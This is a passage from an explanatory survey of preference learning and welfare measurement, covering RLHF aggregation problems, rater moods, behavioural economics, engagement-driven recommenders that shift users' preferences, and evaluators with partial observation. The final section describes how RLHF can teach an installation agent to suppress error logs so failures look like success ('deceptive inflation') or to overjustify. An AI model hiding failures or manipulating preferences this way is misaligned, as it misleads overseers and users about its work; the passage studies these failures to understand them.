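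Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants in 75 countries wrote about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of the responses, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to give unpopular views. The responses averaged only 40 words, so someone who left out a value may still have wanted it. But participants did conflict over guardrails, with some asking for them and others asking for none.

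Suppose three raters each compare answers A and B many times, and the company pools their choices without recording who made them. The table shows how much more each rater values A than B in two possible populations, with beta at 1.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Rater 3 | 0.35 | -8 |
| Share of choices for A | 59% | 59% |
| Total advantage of A | 1.05 | -4 |

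A company that wants the highest total welfare should give answer A to population 1 and answer B to population 2, but the two populations produce the same pooled data. Rater 3 in population 2 already picks B almost every time, so a stronger preference for B hardly changes the votes. If that preference were half as strong, A's share of the votes would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, while its total welfare disadvantage relative to B would shrink from 4 to zero.

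Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with its advantage. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability follows a curve that flattens at both ends. Adding up the raters' values also assumes that a unit of value means the same for each rater, which the comparisons cannot confirm.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

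*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater received. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but a serious loss for those who need it.

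They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another one drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each answer's reward is zero, so the model's predicted average win rate for that answer equals the observed one. The predicted rate always rises with the answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

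Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 0.7. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first.

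B may well be a good compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. But its score depends on which other answers are in the data. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and adding paraphrases of C would raise B's score further. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

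The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

The theorem assumes that each answer can have any score, independently of the others. A real reward model has to generalise, so all its scores depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report that this can also make the model rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first.

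If the effects of hidden context vary in the same way for every answer and are independent between answers, the fitted reward still ranks the answers by their average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. They instead propose a way to detect hidden context.

Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean mu and a standard deviation sigma for each answer, and predicts that A beats B with probability

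Phi((mu_A - mu_B)/√(sigma_A² + sigma_B²)),

where Phi is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the answer.

The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward models received no labels showing which standard applied to which pair, but the method still detected the mixture. With normal distributions, differences between answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89 percent on the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent on the harmlessness data alone.

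They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. They separately measured how often the models agreed with people about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
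| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional with fixed scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judging answers by their lowest 1 percent of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the caution in the last row, since without it the distributional model did worse than the ordinary one. The test also measured which answers the reward models scored higher, not what a chatbot trained on them would write. Caution would not necessarily help the low-income students. If most users slightly dislike reading about the grant, that answer's lowest scores will be poor, and a cautious system may drop it too.

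### How much welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much a method can lose by relying on comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each user's comparisons follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with the same beta for everyone.

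If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (beta/2) × (1 + exp(-beta))/(1 - exp(-beta)).

D is about 1.08 when beta is 1, 2.5 when beta is 5, and 5 when beta is 10. The guarantee therefore gets worse as choices follow utility more reliably, because they reveal less about intensity.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is an even split. Suppose beta is 5 and 2.5 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The rest get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from every other. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority almost always picks it and the majority is very slightly more likely to pick the other, so these effects cancel out. The special answer has an average utility 2.5 times as high as the rest, but this doesn't show in the comparisons, so with many possible answers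 a method will almost certainly miss it.

Gölz and colleagues also consider a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. This limit has the same purpose as the penalty in step 4.

| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about beta when beta is large, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with beta, or have no bound at all |
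| Nash learning | D | At most D |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other allowed policy, rather than scoring each answer separately. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives a mixture of the three. The policy with the highest average utility is one of those opponents, so the Nash policy must win at least half of its comparisons against it, which limits how much lower the Nash policy's average utility can be.

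RLHF does badly when the comparisons concentrate on answers that the final policy can hardly use. Suppose a large majority loves answer c and mildly likes a, while a tiny minority loves b, and most comparisons involve c. Because of the minority, b can beat c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model ranks b above a. If the reference policy almost never gives c, the final policy is effectively limited to a and b, and it gives b. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

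These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and measured welfare with ratings held out of training. With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28. The paper's method, which can serve different coffees to different groups, reduced it to 1.08. The method guarantees a distortion of at most D for every group as the data grow, even when groups overlap, and the distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite. The method works only if the groups are known in advance and the system may treat them differently.

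### Raters whose own state goes unrecorded

Even a single rater can apply different standards at different times. Someone who laughs at the start of an answer may judge the rest more kindly, and someone at the end of a long shift may prefer whatever is easiest to read.

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add such internal states to the standard model. At each step, the rater's state, such as amusement or frustration, depends on the conversation so far and on earlier internal states. The reward depends on both this state and the text. The data include the rater's feedback but not the internal states, so the researchers replace the states with their probabilities given the visible conversation, and prove that this leaves the expected reward of every policy unchanged.

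A simple way to handle such states is to treat each possible conversation as a separate state, but the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. With 20 combinations of state and action per step, there are about ten trillion possible histories of ten steps. Kausik and colleagues prove that the amount of data their algorithms need does not grow exponentially, but they did not test the model on real raters. The model also counts whatever satisfies the rater in the moment as reward, even if the satisfaction comes from a passing mood. It treats a mood carried over from an earlier task only as randomness.

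Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, treat such moods as a source of error. They suggest that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 50 percent of the time, strained raters choose it 70 percent of the time, and strained raters make 40 percent of the choices. The warmer answer then wins 58 percent of the time, and the reward model gives warmth a bonus of 0.32. Collecting more choices from the same workplace would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it. The effect would average out if the raters' moods pushed their choices equally in both directions, but not if most of them were under the same strain.

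So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five testable predictions, a pilot study, and an audit that would look for features such as early and strong emotional validation in models' answers, but they report no measured effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than rank answers. Tracing emotional validation in a model's answers to tired raters would also be hard, because rested raters may like it too.

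### Data that would tell the populations apart

Asking each rater the same question twice would distinguish the two populations in the table of three raters. Raters would repeat their answer 52 percent of the time in population 1 and 86 percent in population 2. This works only if they consider the question afresh the second time, rather than remembering their first choice and sticking to it.

Asking each rater two different questions may work better. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how many comparisons each person has to make for a system to choose well for everyone. Halpern and colleagues report that a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. If utilities are linear in known features, two comparisons per rater can reveal how common each type of rater is, under mild further conditions.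 Asking for the best of three answers can also reveal nearly everything under suitable assumptions. But the training method has to use information about which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning still cannot guarantee a distortion below D when each user makes several comparisons, because both methods pool the comparisons.

With many independent repetitions and a record of who made each choice, an analyst could estimate each rater's utilities up to a constant. Strong preferences would still be hard to measure, because a rater who prefers B to A by 8 picks A only about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one who prefers it by 12 only about once in 160,000. Repeated choices also measure the intensity of a preference only relative to the noise in that rater's choices.

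Numerical ratings measure intensity more directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to ratings by least squares recovers the average utility of each answer, even with hidden context. This requires raters to report utility on a common scale, but one person's 9 may be another's 6. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate intensity, though a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long.

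Recording who the raters are helps in a different way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user, which requires information about the raters. Even a little of this information improves the result. A method like DPO can learn the best policy if it has full feedback from every type, but no such method can do so while using the data efficiently. To check for the effects of strain, a company would also need to record raters' working hours, breaks and earlier tasks, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say are usually missing from the data available for analysis.

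Even if we knew everyone's utilities, we would still have to choose how to combine them. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare when utilities are linear in known features, while keeping the harm to any person or group within a limit that someone still has to set.

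## Welfare that choices and clicks do not show (from 2021)

Maximising total welfare makes sense only if the utilities being added up measure how well people's lives go. If people choose badly, neither raters' comparisons nor records of what people buy, watch and click will measure this. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) observe in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that most alignment research still maximises a single reward function and has not made welfare a core part of its designs. Economists began studying how to measure welfare when people choose badly earlier, and their approaches differ mainly in what they add to the record of choices.

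*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) argues that choices alone cannot reveal welfare, even if people never make mistakes. Someone who picks candy over an apple might be better off if only the apple were on offer, because she finds the temptation of the candy unpleasant. An analyst could ask her to choose whether both are on offer or only the apple. But she might ask for both because giving up the candy would mean admitting that she can't resist it. Someone who felt no temptation would make the same choices but would be no worse off with the candy there.

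With some added assumptions, though, choices can reveal both a mistake and a preference. Suppose a woman can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the first if she has seen no tosses, but the second if the coin has just landed heads three times. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must mistakenly believe that three heads in a row make tails more likely. After three heads, she also prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she is in effect choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she likes oranges better. An analyst who assumed that she knew the odds could not explain this choice, because the bet she turned down gives more of both fruits on average.

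This method needs a setting where it is obvious what the person wants, and it assumes that she makes the same mistake elsewhere. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational account in which she simply enjoys betting on tails after three heads could also fit. They reject that account because it gives no guidance about new cases.

### Counting only some choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank options without guessing at what lies behind people's choices. Roughly, they rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Ana takes the dawn flight when she books in the morning and the flight through Madrid when she books at night, but never takes a 30-hour coach when she could fly. Both flights rank above the coach, but neither ranks above the other. The hour of booking is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may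 affect her choice but that a planner acting for her should ignore.

To rank the flights, an analyst has to set some choices aside as suspect, such as the ones Ana makes at night when she is tired. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, but the analyst cannot tell from the choices alone which ones to set aside. If someone makes a plan and then abandons it, one economist might blame a lapse of self-control, while another might think that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. The criterion is also sensitive to noise. If Ana flies through Madrid on 27 percent of trips, the flights remain unranked under a strict reading of "never", even if she chose Madrid by mistake every time.

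Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The usual explanation is that losses feel larger than gains, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. There may be no correct figure that the students would have reached by reasoning perfectly.

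Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. The tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the customer's state of mind, but there is no such independent ranking for the mug. Asking people how happy they are doesn't provide one either, because their answers depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

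A later reply, *The econ within or the econ above*, argues that economists can purify preferences without an inner agent if they rely on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than on how the person reasons. But valuing the mug at $3.12 both times would be just as consistent as valuing it at $7.12 both times. The person's own corrections can help. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider when their choices broke a rule they had selected, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that some inconsistencies are mistakes by people's own standards, at least with lotteries.

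### Longer sessions that are worth less

A video platform has plenty of data on what its users do but little on how much they benefit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that such a platform can harm its users even if its owners want only to help them. Each user in their model has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. For each video she watches, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

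On average, the considered self wants 1/(1 - q) videos. The impulsive self then keeps the user watching for another p/(1 - p), which are worth nothing to her but still cost W each. This gives

session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

utility = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p).

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Videos on offer | p | q | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
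| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that looks only at average session length cannot distinguish the second row from the third. If it makes the videos more tempting, sessions grow to 15 videos, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user. If the videos become any more tempting, she stops coming, as in the last row. The most engaging selection she will accept therefore leaves her with no benefit. This is true even if the more tempting videos are also more valuable, although making the selection more tempting can then raise her utility at first.

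Other data could separate the two cases. The platform could ask users how long they had meant to stay, or check whether longer sessions come with fewer visitors. It could also interrupt the videos with a break. Users who still want to watch will carry on, so many departures would suggest that temptation was keeping people there. These tests assume that the considered self's judgement is the right one. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt that assumption openly, but it is close to the one that Infante and colleagues dispute.

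### One signal to anchor the others

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate value from many kinds of behaviour at once, using data on millions of Twitter users. They treated whether a user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable and relied on one trusted signal, the anchor. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value. Likes would have been a worse anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

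For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 notifications have no value to their recipients. Users press the button on 50 notifications, after clicking on 10 of them. If clicking does not affect whether people press the button, these 50 are a fair sample of the worthless notifications, so users clicked on about a fifth of all the worthless ones, or 100. If they clicked on 300 notifications in total, they valued the other 200, so a clicked notification has a 67 percent chance of being valuable to its recipient.

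But people may click to find out what a notification is about before they press the button. If a click doubles the chance that they press it, clicked notifications are overrepresented among the 50. In that case, users clicked on only about 56 of the worthless notifications, and a clicked notification has an 81 percent chance of being valuable.

This effect was large in the Twitter data. The researchers started from a 50 percent chance that a notification had value. When their model left out the link between looking and pressing the button, a click lowered that chance to 32 percent and a reply raised it only to 57 percent. When the model included the link, a click raised the chance to 65 percent and a reply raised it to 93 percent.

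The figures depend on several assumptions. The researchers chose the 50 percent themselves. They used notifications that Twitter had sent at random to estimate how people treat worthless ones, assuming that none of the random ones had any value. Their main check was whether the signals came out in a sensible order, which is weak support because they had added the link after an earlier version gave results that made no sense. The anchor also determines what "value" means in the model, so the model may miss some regrets. For example, a user who enjoys watching videos late into the night but regrets it the next morning may never press the button.

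### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users directly what they wanted to see. They recruited 806 people in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm, which ranked by predicted engagement, would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

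The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | -0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
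| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | -0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement and stated preferences therefore agreed slightly for tweets in general but conflicted for political tweets, where people said they wanted less of what the algorithm selected.

The researchers also reordered each person's set of tweets by stated preference. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, though the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from having fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. With only about twenty tweets per person, there may have been few civil ones from opponents to choose from. The study also covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Finally, people may want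 to see more tweets of some kind without being better off for seeing them.

### Preferences that the system changes

A recommender can also change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as tastes, and the system's actions can change that state. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos. The first has a reward of -100 by his own standards, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one has a reward of 100. Three videos give a total reward of 100, so a system that maximises Bob's reward as he judges it at each moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on long-term engagement have roughly this objective.

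Someone therefore has to decide which version of Bob the system should serve. The paper compares eight possibilities and finds a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays off after a single video |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
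| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them become anything better |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait pays off |
| One version singled out as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, so that none does worse than without the system | Often the system can only do nothing |

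Serving the preferences a person starts with can also lead to misery, even though it may sound safest. In an example the paper borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences in the first week might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

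Satisfaction scores for chatbots have the opposite problem. The conversation may already have changed the user by the time they rate it, as in the table's second row. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is good for the user. Better evidence would have to come from outside the conversation, such as how well the user sleeps or gets on with friends some weeks later.

More data would not settle which version of a person's preferences counts. Carroll and colleagues assume the system already knows every reward function and how its actions change them, yet the eight answers still conflict. They also note that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems desirable. If the videos were piano lessons, which Bob hated at first and then loved, the rewards could still be -100 and 100, but few people would object to the influence.

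The last row of the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, since both give an answer only where there is no conflict. An economist can report that a policy's effect on welfare is ambiguous, but an assistant has to choose what to do. In another of the paper's examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant does nothing, it follows her earlier instruction over her later one.

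Work from 2026 looks at how preferences change over longer periods. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and warns that personalised assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer without allowing for changes in the user or society. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should regulate how AI systems influence preferences, not just try to satisfy them. They want changes in preferences to have a sound basis in knowledge, to be free of manipulation and to be ones that people endorse on reflection. They add that even measuring a preference can change it. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

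These conditions use information that the eight objectives leave out. Bob might well endorse his new beliefs on reflection, since he now holds them, so requiring his endorsement would not be enough to protect him. To tell the conspiracy videos from the piano lessons, a developer would also need to check whether the videos' claims are true.

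## Evaluators who see only part of what happened (from 2024)

Ana rates her assistant's bookings from the confirmation email alone, whereas someone who rates a video has watched it. Even if Ana chooses well and knows what is good for her, her rating depends on a guess about what the assistant did.

Lang and colleagues study how such guesses affect RLHF. They drop the assumption that the evaluator sees everything but keep the rest of the standard theory (a single evaluator, a fixed reward function and Boltzmann-rational choice). They find that training can then favour policies that look better to the evaluator than the best policy but perform worse. Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs does not always solve the problem.

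### Training on how good things look

In their main example, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, software that lets other programs compute on the card. The evaluator sees only the log. Working drivers are worth 1 to her, and working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r, because she dislikes not being told. In the numbers below, r is 1.

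Once the drivers work, the agent can stop, try installing CUDA with normal logging, or try installing it with errors suppressed. If it suppresses errors and the installation fails, the log shows only the drivers, exactly as if the agent had stopped. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent suppresses errors.

In the model, an observation function O gives what the evaluator sees in each state, so a trajectory s produces a sequence of observations O(s). When she sees a sequence o, she assigns a probability B(s given o) to each trajectory that might have produced it. The belief matrix B contains these probabilities, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each trajectory. If a log that shows only the drivers makes her think it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure, the row for that log has 0.5 in each of those two columns and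 0 in the others.

Multiplying B by the list of true returns G gives BG, the list of returns she expects from each log. Stopping has a return of 1 and a hidden failure -5, so she expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-5) = -2 from the ambiguous log. Her comparisons follow the usual Boltzmann formula, with these expectations in place of the true returns.

Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as comparisons of the trajectories themselves. With unlimited comparisons it therefore infers, up to a constant,

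G_obs(s) = (BG)(O(s)),

which is the return that the trajectory seems to have. The policy that comes out of training maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, when it should maximise J, the average of G. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem, since it learns from the same comparisons.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time. With normal logging, the agent gets a return of 11 when the installation succeeds and -4 when it fails, which averages 3.5, and the evaluator sees exactly what happened. With errors suppressed, the returns are 11 and -5, which average 3. But to the evaluator, each hidden failure seems to be worth -2, so this policy seems to average 4.5, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors.

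A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If she gives a hidden failure probability p_H when the log mentions only the drivers, that log seems to be worth 1 - p_H(5 + r). A visible failure is worth -4, so hiding failures pays when

p_H < 5/(5 + r).

When r is 1, the agent has a reason to hide something unless she is at least 83 percent sure that it is doing so. The threshold falls to 50 percent when r is 5, because suspected hiding then counts more heavily against the agent. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with various penalties and beliefs, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the thresholds given by the formula.

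### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Suspicion has a cost of its own, because it also falls on an agent that was right to stop. To describe both problems, Lang and colleagues define two errors for each trajectory:

overestimation E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) - G(s))

underestimation E-(s) = max(0, G(s) - G_obs(s)).

When the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure, she overestimates the failure by 3 and underestimates stopping by 3. Averaging these errors over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's overestimation and underestimation errors.

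A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and J_obs are both higher than those of the truly best policy. Hiding errors meets both conditions in the case above, since it raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5 and J_obs from 3.5 to 4.5. It is enough that training for good ratings systematically produces false beliefs, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone.

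A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower than those of the truly best policy. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

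The installation agent does something similar when CUDA is unlikely to work. The table also includes a case where the chance of success is 10 percent and the evaluator is 90 percent sure that a failure has been hidden if the log mentions only the drivers.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance | Apparent value, 50% chance | True value, 10% chance | Apparent value, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
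| Stop | 1 | -2 | 1 | -4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | -2.5 | -2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | -3.4 | -2.9 |

If the installation has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the agent should stop. But stopping looks very bad to this evaluator, so RLHF teaches the agent to attempt the installation anyway, to show that it is not hiding anything. A more trusting evaluator would not help, because the agent would then hide its errors. Trying CUDA with errors hidden produces a visible success if it works, and if it fails, the same ambiguous log that stopping always produces. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping whatever the evaluator believes, so ordinary RLHF can never teach the agent to stop.

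In a second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The agent can prove success with a verbose log, which the evaluator would rather not see. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the verbose log, the best policy is to install NumPy quietly. RLHF doesn't teach this either, since skipping NumPy avoids the risk of an error message. If the evaluator sees a log that doesn't mention NumPy and believes the probability of a quiet success is above 30 percent, the agent skips the installation and gets credit for it. Below 30 percent, it produces the verbose log.

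### Why one of the two must occur

Lang and colleagues prove that, if observations are deterministic, a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. At least one of the two errors is zero for any trajectory, so E+(s) - E-(s) = G_obs(s) - G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

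average overestimation - average underestimation = J_obs - J.

Switching from the truly best policy to the learned one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side goes up. The left-hand side must also go up, so overestimation must increase or underestimation must decrease. An increase in overestimation along with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a decrease in underestimation along with the lower J is called overjustification. Skipping NumPy can be both, because the evaluator overestimates the agent that skips it and would sometimes have underestimated the agent that installs it quietly.

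*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs - J. The learned policy's evaluation error must exceed the best policy's by at least the true value lost relative to the best policy. In the first installation case, hiding errors adds 1.5 to the evaluation error and loses 0.5 of true value. In the second, the pointless attempt at CUDA adds 5.4 and loses 3.5. The inequality also implies that if the evaluation error never differed by more than 1 between policies, training on the evaluator's feedback could not lose more than 1 of true value.

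Neither the theorem nor the inequality implies that overestimation alone is a sign of failure. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the evaluator overestimates the best policy, and others where the evaluator underestimates a bad one. An agent can also mislead the evaluator about things it did not cause. In one of their examples, the starting state is random, and the agent gives up reward to hide a bad start or reveal a good one.

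The assumption of deterministic observations means that each state always looks the same to the evaluator, though different states may look alike. If the same state could randomly produce different logs, the recorded choices between two trajectories would average over the possible logs. Because the choice formula is nonlinear, working backwards from these averages does not give G_obs, and the proof that RLHF maximises J_obs fails. The accounting of errors still holds for any policy that looks better than another but is worse.

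### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Part of the problem is misspecification, since ordinary RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. But even if engineers knew B exactly and used it in the choice formula, they could learn only BG, up to a constant, from unlimited comparisons. Different returns G can give the same BG, so they might still be unable to recover G.

Suppose two outcomes look alike and the evaluator gives each a probability of one half. She values what she sees at 4 whether their returns are 6 and 2 or 0 and 8, so she gives the same feedback in both cases. An agent that can choose between the outcomes should pick the first if the returns are 6 and 2, and the second if they are 0 and 8. Picking wrongly loses 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, and the agent can't learn which case it is in from any number of further comparisons.

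The general result is that a return function fits all the feedback if and only if it has the form

G + G' + c,

where c is a constant and G' meets two conditions. First, it must lie in the kernel of B, which means that it averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for everything she might see. The change from (6, 2) to (0, 8) adds -6 to one return and 6 to the other, which averages to zero at even odds. Second, some reward function must be able to produce G' as a sum of rewards along each trajectory. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G' the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, feedback determines the return of every trajectory up to a constant, just as it does for an evaluator who sees everything.

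This return ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping because it can change the best policy even in the environment where the evaluator gave her feedback. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the environment stays the same.

The CUDA example has this ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's feedback therefore reveals only the average of the rewards for these two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her choices fit rewards of 10 and 10, but they also fit 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors, even though the engineers had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

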